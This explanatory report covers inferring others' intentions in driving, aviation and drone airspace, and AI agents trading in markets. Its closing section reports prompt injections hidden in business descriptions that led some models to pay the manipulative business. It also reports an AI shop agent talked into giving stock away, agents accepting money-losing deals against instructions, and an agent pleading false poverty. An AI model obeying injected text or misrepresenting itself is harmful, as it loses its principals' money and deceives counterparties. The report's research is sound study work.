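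An automated car's own actions affect what other road users do. If it slows down, the waiting driver is more likely to pull out, so the forecast and the car's plan depend on each other. One solution is to make a separate forecast for each plan the car is considering. Baniodeh and colleagues' network can represent reactions within a single forecast, because it predicts each road user's next step from everyone's previous steps.

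Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, tested how much the link between the automated car's path and the traffic around it matters. The network predicted six scenes, each pairing a path for the car with movements for everyone else. For each plan, the planner gave more weight to scenes in which the car's path was similar, multiplying each scene's weight by exp(−d/τ), where d is the average distance between the plan and that path. A scene whose path was on average 4 metres from the plan kept 37% of its weight when τ was 4 metres and 2% when τ was 1 metre.

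Wang then broke the link by pairing each of the car's learned paths with every learned set of traffic movements, keeping the overall probability of each the same. This could not change the scores for individual road users, but it changed the planner's choice in 3.0% of cases with τ at 4 metres and 8.1% with τ at 1 metre. It is unclear whether the original pairings led to better choices, because the differences in outcome were small enough to be due to chance and breaking the link also spread the weights more evenly. The recorded traffic also couldn't react to a new choice.

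Even a correct joint forecast can mislead a planner about cause and effect. In many recordings, a car goes ahead because the other driver has already slowed down. A network trained on them may learn that other drivers tend to give way when the car goes ahead, and the planner may then act as if going ahead will make them give way. More recordings of the same kind won't remove the ambiguity, but the car could gather some evidence by edging forward and observing how the other driver responds.

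### Current results and what they mean for driving

The table shows leading published results from 2025 and 2026. Models must predict six seconds of movement for Argoverse 2 and eight for Waymo. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal contests in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open.

| Benchmark | Method | minFDE, best of six | Miss rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
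| Argoverse 2, one road user | IMR | 1.08 m | 12% | Brier-minFDE 1.63 (lower is better) |
| Argoverse 2, several road users | IMR | 1.08 m | 15% | Brier-minFDE 1.59 |
| Waymo, one road user | DONUT-NLL, paths spread out | 1.33 m | 9.0% | Soft mAP 0.50 (higher is better) |
| Waymo, two interacting road users | Parallel ModeSeq | 1.69 m | 37.8% | Soft mAP 0.30 |

On Waymo's data, the joint miss rate for two road users is about four times the rate for one, partly because both predicted paths must be right and partly because Waymo selected scenes with interesting interactions. IMR combines the outputs of ten networks, and its designers say its heavy computation limits its use in real time. Benchmark inputs are also cleaner than the data a moving car collects. According to *Mind the Noise* (2026), the makers of Argoverse 2 processed its tracks after recording to make them smooth and accurate.

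Bouzidi and colleagues tested whether more accurate predictors lead to better driving. They connected several predictors to two planners and ran 50 simulated scenes in which the automated car had to interact with another road user. Wayformer's forecasts were less accurate in these scenes than on its ordinary test data, with a minFDE of 1.95 metres compared with 1.07 metres.

The choice of planner made more difference than the predictor. One planner used only the predicted path with the highest weight for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared for several possible paths and kept its first movements the same for all of them, so it could delay its decision until the situation was clearer. The contingency planner had fewer collisions with every predictor, though it drove 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second slower. It collided in 8% of scenes when paired with a predictor called MTR,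 and in 2% when paired with a version of MTR that had 86% fewer parameters.

Those percentages represent four collisions and one collision, too few to show that the smaller network is safer. The other road users replayed recorded movements and never braked for the automated car. This probably explains some of the collisions, since the planner that used one path still crashed in 12% of scenes when it knew exactly what everyone else would do.

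Baniodeh and colleagues found a closer link between prediction and driving. They trained networks of different sizes on 447,000 hours of driving data to forecast traffic and plan the car's path together. As training computation increased, both the forecasts and the simulated driving improved. This is compatible with the earlier result, because making one design much larger is a different change from swapping predictors whose scores differ by a few centimetres.

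### Will the pedestrian cross?

Many researchers try to predict whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car, which is a simpler question than where the person will be. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) describes a typical test, in which a model is given 0.53 seconds of video and predicts whether the person will cross one to two seconds later. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels between 14 and 28 metres in that time.

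Useful cues to whether a pedestrian will cross include their movement, where they are looking, and nearby signs and signals, but these can be ambiguous. *ACIT* (2025) shows one pedestrian who looks towards the car, hesitates and does not cross, and another who changes direction at a junction, hesitates and then crosses. *Traffic-Aware Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) reports 84.65% accuracy for a model that uses traffic signs, compared with 79% for an earlier baseline. The two models also differ in other ways, so the signs may not account for the whole gain.

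The two most widely used datasets are JAAD, which has 346 video clips, and PIE, which is almost ten times larger. As *TrajFusionNet* (2025) notes, all of PIE's footage is from Toronto in clear weather. PIE also includes the speed of the car carrying the camera, which could make the task too easy. A human driver often slows for someone who is about to cross, so a model may learn to infer the driver's judgement from the car's speed, which it could not do in an automated car with no human driver.

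*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports some of the best recent results, with 92% accuracy on PIE, 91% on all of JAAD and 74% on the part of JAAD that concentrates on people near the road. The last figure is only slightly better than the score of about 72% that a model would get by always answering "crossing". That part contains 495 people who cross and 191 who don't, according to *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025).

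The full JAAD dataset adds 2,100 people who are away from the road and not crossing. Always predicting "not crossing" on this dataset would be about 82% accurate. The model with 91% accuracy found 78% of the people who crossed, and 74% of its "crossing" predictions were correct. On PIE, it found 81% of the people who crossed. Missing about one crossing pedestrian in five would be unacceptable if a car relied on this prediction alone, though a real car would keep tracking pedestrians and update its forecast.

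Most of these tests use a person's action as the measure of their intention. Someone who wants to cross but waits for the car to pass counts as "not crossing", although they may step out as soon as the car slows. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out that PIE labels intention and action separately. A planner needs both, because the car's own behaviour can determine whether the person acts on the intention.

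### What operators disclose, and what crash figures reveal

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current system in general terms. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while another uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Both feed a "World Decoder" that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own path. A diagram in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, also shows both outputs coming from the same decoder, so prediction and planning are less separate than in the three-stage design. To judge the predictions, an outsider would also need to know how often they are wrong on public roads, how well the predicted probabilities match what happens, and what the cars do when a prediction fails.

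Crash statistics measure the safety of the whole driving system, not just its predictions. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence about the system's safety. It also rules out prediction errors regularly causing injuries, at least on the roads where Waymo operates and in the way its cars drive.

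But a low crash rate doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, because a car can predict badly and stay safe by keeping its distance, driving slowly or braking quickly. Waymo's figures also count crashes regardless of fault, including any in which the car predicted correctly but couldn't avoid being hit. Results by type of crash are somewhat more informative. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a study of 56 million miles that found 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. To avoid these crashes, a car has to anticipate what others will do, but it also has to see them and stop in time, and the results don't separate these abilities.

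Crashes are also too rare to be a direct measure of prediction. Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, an 82% reduction, which implies that they had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. If the cars average 25 miles per hour and forecast ten times a second, they make around two billion rounds of forecasts for each injury crash. Almost all wrong forecasts must therefore end without an injury, so they don't appear in the injury figures.

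Comparing companies is even harder. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from a safety institute funded by US insurers, examined 736 crashes with the automation switched on and classified 22% as serious enough to report to the police. Only Waymo had mileage figures available, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. Even with those rates, identifying a prediction error would require the vehicle's record of its predictions. Investigators used such records to trace prediction failures in individual crashes, including the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona.

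## How is intent established between aircraft and drones?

Pilots rarely have to infer where another airliner is going from how it flies. Airlines file their routes in advance, aircraft transmit their positions, and controllers instruct pilots. If those arrangements fail, onboard equipment calculates an escape manoeuvre that doesn't depend on the other aircraft's goal. Drones fit this system less well because some operators share their plans and others share nothing.

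### Plans, positions and instructions

A flight plan records an aircraft's goal before takeoff. On the evening of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo flight collided with a Tupolev 154. According to the official German report on the collision, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the Boeing's plan gave its route from Bergamo to Brussels, a cruising speed of 463 knots, a cruising altitude of 36,000 feet and a flight time of 1 hour 11 minutes. The Tupolev's plan, from Moscow to Barcelona, was just as complete, but neither plan could show that the two aircraft would reach the same point at the same time.

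*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes layers of protection that start with the design of the airspace, in which eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes (in thousands of feet) and westbound aircraft at even ones. Transponders answer radio signals from the ground and other aircraft with their own aircraft's identity and altitude. Many aircraft also broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B.

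When a controller tells a crew to descend to 35,000 feet, everyone listening on that frequency learns what the aircraft should do next. Controllers use this information to keep aircraft apart. It is more useful than a forecast based on past behaviour, as long as the crew obeys the instruction.

Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once every 650 million flight hours, nearly 100 times less often than in 1970. Katz and colleagues credit better air traffic control, training and onboard equipment, so the decline doesn't show how much each contributed.

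### Projecting a path without a purpose

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is the last layer of protection against collisions on most airliners. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

A booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains how the system decides when to alert. It estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest:

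time in seconds = distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots × 3,600

It similarly estimates the time until they reach the same altitude. Both times must fall below a threshold, although a small enough separation can substitute for a short time. The thresholds depend on the aircraft's own altitude.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
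| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None | None |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 300 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 700 ft |

Suppose two airliners at 36,000 feet fly straight towards each other at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. The traffic advisory comes when they are 12 nautical miles apart and the resolution advisory at 8.75. If one were instead overtaking the other by only 20 knots, the formula would still give 36 seconds at 0.2 nautical miles, which is too close to be safe. TCAS II therefore also applies a minimum distance, 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at that altitude.

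To choose a manoeuvre, the system assumes that the other aircraft will keep its present speed and direction. It calculates the result of climbing and of descending, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. It then selects the mildest advisory that achieves the required separation.

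With 35 seconds left, a pilot who responds after five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute will climb or descend about 710 feet. If the other pilot does the same in the opposite direction, they will pass about 1,420 feet apart.

Ignoring a crew's purpose causes some unnecessary alerts. For example, an aircraft might be climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another in level flight, with instructions to stop 1,000 feet below it. At 1,750 feet below, the climbing aircraft is 35 seconds from the other's altitude and meets the vertical test for a resolution advisory, though its crew intends to level off. The designers later adjusted the rules to allow more time for the aircraft to show that it is levelling off. They also made the first advisory milder in some encounters where both crews probably intend to level off. The rules now allow for this common intention, but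 the system still doesn't infer what a particular crew intends.

### Agreeing on opposite manoeuvres

When both aircraft carry TCAS II, their units exchange what the FAA calls intent messages. If one unit selects a climb, it sends a message restricting the other to a descent. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The intent in these messages is only the direction of the next manoeuvre, so the units can cooperate without information about destinations.

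Simulations cited by Katz and colleagues suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews follow its advisories. Some of the extra protection would come from having two aircraft move instead of one, even if they exchanged no messages.

### Planning for an uncertain path

A newer system, ACAS X, replaces the single projected path with a probability model. The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, gives pilots the same kinds of vertical advisories as TCAS II and chooses among them using a table that its designers calculate in advance.

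For vertical advisories, the table uses the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The model assumes that the other aircraft may accelerate up or down at random, with an average acceleration of zero, and allows for variation in how quickly the pilot responds. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They then work backwards from the moment of collision, calculating the expected penalty for each action in each situation.

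An example with invented numbers shows why waiting may be the best choice. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory. The other aircraft is at almost the same altitude, and nobody can tell whether it will end up above or below. Advising a climb now leaves a 0.05% chance of collision, so the expected penalty is 5 + 10 = 15. Waiting leaves a 0.04% chance, because the system can choose a better direction later, and a 50% chance of needing an advisory then, so the expected penalty is 4 + 5 = 9. A few seconds later, when the other aircraft has begun to descend and a collision is more likely without action, advising a climb may have the lower expected penalty.

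In flight, ACAS X also allows for errors in its sensors. It considers several possible positions and speeds, weights the table's values by how likely each is, and selects the action with the best weighted average.

This still models movement rather than goals. Its random accelerations don't account for any instruction to level off, so it may allow for movements that a controller would consider unlikely. However, it doesn't need a list of candidate goals, so it can't go wrong because the true goal is missing from the list. That suits a system that must work in the last minute before a possible collision, when the other crew may be lost, mistaken or responding to an emergency.

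### What went wrong over Überlingen

The Boeing from Bergamo and the Tupolev approached each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft, and both had working TCAS II units. The BFU reconstructed the final 50 seconds from flight recorders, TCAS data, radio recordings and radar.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
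|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 ft |
| 36 | TCAS advises "descend"; crew begin to do so about two seconds later | Crew begin to descend; TCAS advises "climb" | Finishes the instruction |
| 29 | Continues descending | Crew acknowledge the repeated instruction and continue descending | Repeats the instruction |
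| 22 | TCAS advises "increase descent" | | |
| 13 | Crew report a TCAS descent | | Misses the report while dealing with another aircraft |
| 8 | | TCAS advises "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The alerts came almost exactly when expected from the thresholds. The aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, so 35 seconds corresponds to 6.9 nautical miles. The units also issued compatible instructions. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so directing it to descend and the Tupolev to climb did not require either to cross the other's altitude.

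The messages between the units could only contain the advisory each had selected, not whether the crew would follow it. In the Tupolev, the copilot said that TCAS was advising a climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, but both units had selected manoeuvres on the assumption that the Tupolev would climb.

The controller saw the Tupolev begin its descent, believed he had resolved the conflict, and turned to an Airbus approaching another airport. He could not see the TCAS advisories, one of which led the Boeing to descend too. The BFU concluded that his instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed near 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended. If the Tupolev had stayed level instead, the Boeing's descent would probably also have prevented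 the collision, by putting about 1,100 feet between them.

The people involved had some chances to notice the conflict. The Boeing's captain could hear the instruction to the Tupolev, but his own "descend" advisory sounded during the last second of that instruction and drew his attention. His copilot was away from his seat and not wearing a headset. The Boeing's crew reported their descent while the Airbus's crew was calling the controller. The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead to the right when it was to the left, and their captain apparently searched the wrong part of the sky. Neither crew could judge the danger by eye until the last few seconds because it was night and the aircraft were closing so fast.

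TCAS II could reverse its advice during an encounter, but only if an aircraft was more than 100 feet above or below the other in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev did not meet this condition because they were descending together. Version 7.1 of TCAS II added a rule for encounters in which one crew does not follow its advisory and both aircraft climb or descend together.

The crews also lacked a clear common rule. The Tupolev's operations manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, while international guidance allowed for the pilot's judgement. The BFU found the regulations incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed the air navigation company for tolerating night shifts in which one controller worked while the other rested. Under current FAA guidance, pilots should follow a resolution advisory when it conflicts with a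 controller's instruction. Controllers must not contradict an advisory once a crew has reported it, but this safeguard still depends on the controller hearing the report.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) requires TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers, but it exempts drones. Katz and colleagues report that the United States requires TCAS on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off weight above 15,000 kilograms.

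### Drones that share their plans

Drone operators can avoid conflicts by sharing where and when they plan to fly, without disclosing what they are delivering. Suppose one operator plans to fly a drone along a street between 60 and 80 metres up from 14:00 to 14:06, and another plans to cross the street at 70 metres at 14:04. The two planned volumes overlap, so the second operator can cross at 90 metres or wait until 14:07.

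This comparison of plans before take-off is called strategic deconfliction. It works only if the drones keep to their plans, so conformance monitoring checks their positions during the flight. If the first drone drifts out of its volume, others can no longer use its plan to predict where it will be, and they have to rely on its position and movement.

In the EU, the 2021 U-space regulation applies in airspace that a member state designates for the purpose. Operators there must submit their planned path in space and time and get authorisation before each flight. The United States has proposed a broader system for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* explains that data service providers would offer deconfliction and monitoring, and that operators could act as their own provider.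 According to Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146*, operators would have to connect to such a provider.

That system was not yet in force in early December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline. Under existing rules, a data service provider needs a letter of acceptance from the FAA tied to specific waivers (*FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line*, AIN, 2026).

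The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. Aircraft arriving at or leaving airports would be among the exceptions. The FAA reopened public comments on this requirement in January. A pilot must notice a drone to yield to it, and small drones are harder to notice. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, drones in the highest-risk operations would have to detect all nearby aircraft, including those that broadcast nothing.

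Drones may also need different escape manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues explain that versions of ACAS X for drones use lower climb and descent rates and can also advise turns. When two aircraft avoid each other vertically, one should climb and the other descend, but the rule for turns depends on their positions. If they meet head-on, they should turn the same way, such as both to the right. If one is overtaking the other, they should turn opposite ways. The best combination is less clear when their paths cross, so one version uses a separate table to choose the message it sends to the other aircraft.

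### What remote identification leaves out

Remote identification works like an electronic number plate. The US rule, adopted in 2021, requires most drones that must be registered to broadcast an identity, their position and speed, and the location of the control station or take-off point. The EU has a similar requirement for many drones. These broadcasts let an observer track a drone and perhaps find its pilot, but they don't include the drone's destination or the reason for the flight.

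A drone hovering beside a power station might be inspecting it with permission, filming it as a hobby or looking for weaknesses. The broadcast would be the same in each case. An observer can still narrow the possibilities by checking whether the identified operator is the inspection company. If the drone broadcasts nothing, the observer can rely only on its own sensors.

### Inferring the purpose of a silent drone

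The observer first has to establish that the object is a drone. According to *Distinguishing Aerial Intruders from Trajectory Data* (2021), the difficulty of telling drones from harmless intruders such as birds is a major barrier to using counter-drone technology. The paper's method classifies an object by comparing its path with models of how different kinds of intruder move. The object's type is not evidence of hostility on its own.

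*Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (2023) goes further by estimating a drone's next destination while tracking it. The paper tests this method on data from a Thales radar, including data on a drone surveying an area by flying between preset points. It compares a basic model with one in which the drone keeps a destination for a while and then switches to another. The second model, which resembles Baker and colleagues' changing-goal model, responded faster when the drone turned toward a new point.

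The study also used the method to look for malicious intent and give early warning of threats. A survey flight is a good test of whether the method can predict the next waypoint, since the GPS record shows where the drone went, but it is a much weaker test of whether the method can detect malice. A lost hobbyist and an attacker may both fly a drone towards a runway, and correctly predicting the destination would not distinguish them. Measuring an error rate for hostile intent would require recordings of both harmful and harmless flights, with the pilots' purposes established from other evidence.

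Even a low error rate could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 silent drones near an airport is hostile, and a recogniser flags 95% of hostile drones and 5% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 drones, it would flag 95 hostile and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about one in 1,000 harmless drones. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 representative harmless flights with no false alarms.

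## What can a software agent learn about the goals of those it trades with?

A software agent in a market sees little besides messages, offers and payments. Suppose a shop's agent gets a question about headphones from an agent it has never dealt with. It would be useful to learn who the other agent's principal is (the person or company it acts for), how urgently they need the headphones, and their reservation price (the worst price they would accept, which for a buyer is the most they would pay). It would also be useful to learn whether they mean to buy at all, since the question might come from a rival shop checking prices.

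Even an agent's principal, the party it acts for, is easy to misidentify. *The first agent payment was a pizza* (Neely, 2026) describes a UK trial in which an AI agent arranged the purchase of nine mini pizzas from Papa Johns by bank payment. According to TrueLayer, a company involved in the trial, the agent belonged to Papa Johns, so a customer who took it for a personal assistant would have misjudged whose interests it served. Shopkeeping agents can misjudge their visitors too. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Wall Street Journal journalists talked one into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

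Driving somewhere takes time and fuel, and everyone nearby can see it. A buyer's agent can send a message with almost no effort, and the seller can't see what it is saying to other shops. A rival can ask about headphones as easily as a customer can, so the seller can't tell from the question alone which of them is asking. Actions that require giving something up, such as paying a deposit or turning down a good offer, are better evidence.

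### Learning from refusals

Opponent modelling means estimating what another negotiator wants, or how it will behave, from its conduct in the negotiation. According to *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019), agents usually try to estimate the other side's preferences, bidding and acceptance strategies, private deadline and reservation price. Some methods count how often each option appears in the other side's bids, on the assumption that negotiators keep asking for what they care about, and others use Bayes' rule. Opponent modelling is useful, according to *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), because a negotiator that knows which offers the other side will accept can look among them for the one it likes best.

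Suppose a seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to value a good at 100 or 140, and offers it at 110. A low-value buyer always refuses. A high-value buyer refuses 40% of the time, hoping for a better price. If the buyer refuses, the probability that it has the high value is:

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.29

Now suppose the seller paid 70 for the good and can make one last offer. At 100, either type of buyer accepts and the seller makes 30. At 140, only the high-value buyer accepts, and the probability of facing that buyer is 0.29, so the expected profit is 0.29 × 70, or about 20. The seller should drop its price to 100.

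But a high-value buyer that foresees this will refuse more often, because paying 100 after a refusal is better than paying 110 now. If high-value buyers learn to always refuse, both types are equally likely to refuse, and the probability of a high value stays at 0.5 after a refusal. The seller's best last offer is then 140, with an expected profit of 35, and high-value buyers no longer gain by refusing. The strategies are stable only when high-value buyers refuse 75% of the time and the seller drops to 100 after 75% of refusals. A refusal then lowers the probability of a high value only to 0.43.

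The 40% figure can therefore change in response to what sellers do. If a seller estimated it from old negotiations and acted on the estimate, buyers would have a reason to behave differently. The problem is milder in traffic, where drivers also react to the car observing them, because buyers gain directly when a seller misreads them.

An agent can also learn from what the other party says. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines numerical offers with what negotiators say about their preferences. Its method did better than methods that used the numbers alone or asked a language model to guess. It estimates which issues matter to each party, but the paper leaves estimating reservation prices to future work.

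### When both negotiators are language models

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over how much stock a retailer would buy and at what price. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller initially considered the two equally likely. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and compared their behavior with the best strategies game theory prescribes.

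In theory, when the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts the first offer and a low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counteroffer, so the seller can tell them apart by their first response. When the language models played, high-demand buyers took an average of 2.88 rounds to agree and low-demand buyers 3.08, across both orders of play, compared with 1.00 and 1.51 in theory. A seller could therefore infer little about a buyer's demand from how long it held out, although the content of the buyer's offers may have revealed more.

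Acceptance was also less informative than it should be. Normally, an observer can conclude that any price an agent accepts is no worse than the agent's reservation price. But the weakest models in the study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The mid-range models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the strongest models never did.

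In Liang and Xu's experiment, urgency had the largest effect on how the two sides divided the gains. Each agent had a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after a round's delay, and these factors accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain. But Liang and Xu told each agent the other's discount factor, so neither had to infer it. In a real market it would be hidden and hard to interpret. A round between language models takes seconds, so even a desperate buyer can refuse five offers in a row and lose very little time. And a company that urgently needs stock can instruct its agent to bargain as if it could wait, so an observer that correctly inferred the agent's patience would be wrong about the company's.

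A model's own bargaining tendencies also make its principal's goals harder to infer. When a model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer got 70% of the gains on average with Alibaba's Qwen models and 40% with OpenAI's. A buyer's agent may therefore bargain hard because its principal has a low reservation price or because the model tends to favour buyers. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that an observer who sees only behaviour can't separate what an actor wants from how it chooses.

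### How a shopping agent can reveal a budget

A buyer willing to pay a high price may refuse offers to hide this, but its questions may still reveal it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one language model shop for headphones from another in 720 conversations. Half of the buyers had a budget of $50 to $500 and instructions to keep it secret. The rest had no budget, only a description of a consumer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, to which Alavi and Nozari had privately assigned a figure in the same range. Another copy of the model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

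With the descriptions, the estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the assigned figure, from an average of $88 for the student to $510 for the audiophile, compared with only $0.21 per dollar with the secret budgets. Removing details such as occupation and lifestyle from the finished conversations reduced the $1.00 increase only to $0.93. A buyer still reveals something about its budget, without mentioning one, when it asks whether better noise cancellation is worth an extra $40.

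These results show that an agent can leak information without disobeying any instruction, but not that a seller could estimate a real person's spending limit as accurately. No real consumers took part, and the assigned figures reflect what Alavi and Nozari thought students and audiophiles would spend. A real student might be willing to pay $300. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, so the buyer's behavior and the estimates of its limit reflected the same assumptions about how these groups shop.

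Alavi and Nozari argue that instructions can't prevent this kind of leak, but deleting details from a finished conversation differs from telling an agent to reveal less when it shops. They suggest changing the system instead, for example by putting an anonymising intermediary between buyer and seller, though this would make the agent somewhat less able to tailor its choices.

### Magentic Marketplace

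Negotiations between two agents leave out search and competition. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation that includes both, which Microsoft researchers released in October 2025. Each simulated customer has an assistant agent, and each business has a service agent. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals and pay. It doesn't know at first which businesses can meet the customer's request or at what price, and the businesses don't know the customer's budget or preferences.

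The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The score for each purchase was:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items, so a customer who pays an average price for the right meal gains as much as they spend, and one who buys the wrong meal loses everything they paid. The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20b, Qwen3-14b and Qwen3-4b). Developers have since released much stronger models.

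When the system gave assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash asked for the missing details and came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. With ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

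Asking works only if the other side is honest, so Bansal and colleagues also put manipulative text in some business descriptions. Some had fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others had prompt injections, which are text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly resisted, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injections often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to send every payment to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also led GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b to buy from it more often.

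This test measured where the money went, not whether an agent recognised an attempt to mislead it. An assistant that ignores all awards would resist fake ones just as well as one that recognises them, but it would also ignore a restaurant's real awards.

The assistants also strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. They rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5, which is below the 10- to 30-fold advantage that Bansal and colleagues describe for the fastest business. If the competing proposals were equally good, taking the first wouldn't leave the customer worse off, so these rates alone don't prove that assistants would turn down a better offer that came later.

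A sale normally suggests that the buyer preferred this offer to the alternatives. But if the buyer's agent accepts the first suitable offer it sees, the sale may show only that the business replied quickly, which makes it harder for the business to learn what its customers want.

### Trials with real goods

AI agents still place few orders in some large markets. Neely reports that during Halloween week, Uber received four ride bookings and about 500 food orders from other companies' AI agents, out of roughly 320 million orders. Use may be growing faster elsewhere. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's statement that shopping is the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases average more than $200.

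The most detailed trial of trade between agents is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

One employee, Rowan, had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised for a bike, said it had up to $100 to spend, pleaded poverty, and bargained a $75 bike down to $65. The $100 was Rowan's real budget, but the hardship was a joke, so a seller that believed both claims would have been wrong about Rowan's need. Another agent said it had replied late because it was busy moving house.

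Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market, two of which assigned some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, an owner's broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku. The owner was no more eager to sell in the second case, so an observer would have been wrong to take the low price as a sign of urgency. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

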